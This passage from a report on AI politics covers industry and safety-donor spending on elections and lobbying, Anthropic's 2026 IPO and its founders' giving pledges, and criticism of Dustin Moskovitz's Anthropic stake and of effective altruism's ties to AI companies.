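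AI companies and investors have spent more directly on elections and lobbying. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying that year. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These figures cover only opening commitments for the 2026 midterms and one company's lobbying, but they suggest that the industry had the advantage in electoral politics, while safety donors had spent years paying for the research and staff that politicians draw on between elections.

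Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could upset that balance. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI policy and how much to global health or animal welfare. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) already counts the newly rich staff, including those merely curious about effective altruism, as a gain for the movement.

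### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

In 2021, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, while his foundation was paying for research on how the government should treat companies like Anthropic. When Politico asked about this in 2023, he promised that any returns would go to philanthropy. Levine said it was misguided to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller rivals.

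Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The Washington Examiner put the stake's reported value at about $500 million. It would now be worth billions, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The transfer addresses the suspicion of personal greed, but a subtler conflict remains because the nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

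Investors take such ties as proof that effective altruists want to regulate their rivals out of business. Other critics worry that the ties will stop the movement from restraining AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The same magazine has published an essay by Hendrycks, whom investors cast as the movement's agent in Sacramento, warning that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. Similar criticism appeared in 2023, when a commenter in the EA Forum thread *politico article on open phil horizon fellowship and ea* cited the activist Holly Elmore. She had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence with the companies.

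Moskovitz now says publicly that Anthropic and every other leading developer should slow down. He said this while Anthropic was raising more than $80 billion from the stock market, which suggests that his early investment and board observer seat had not given him much control over its pace.
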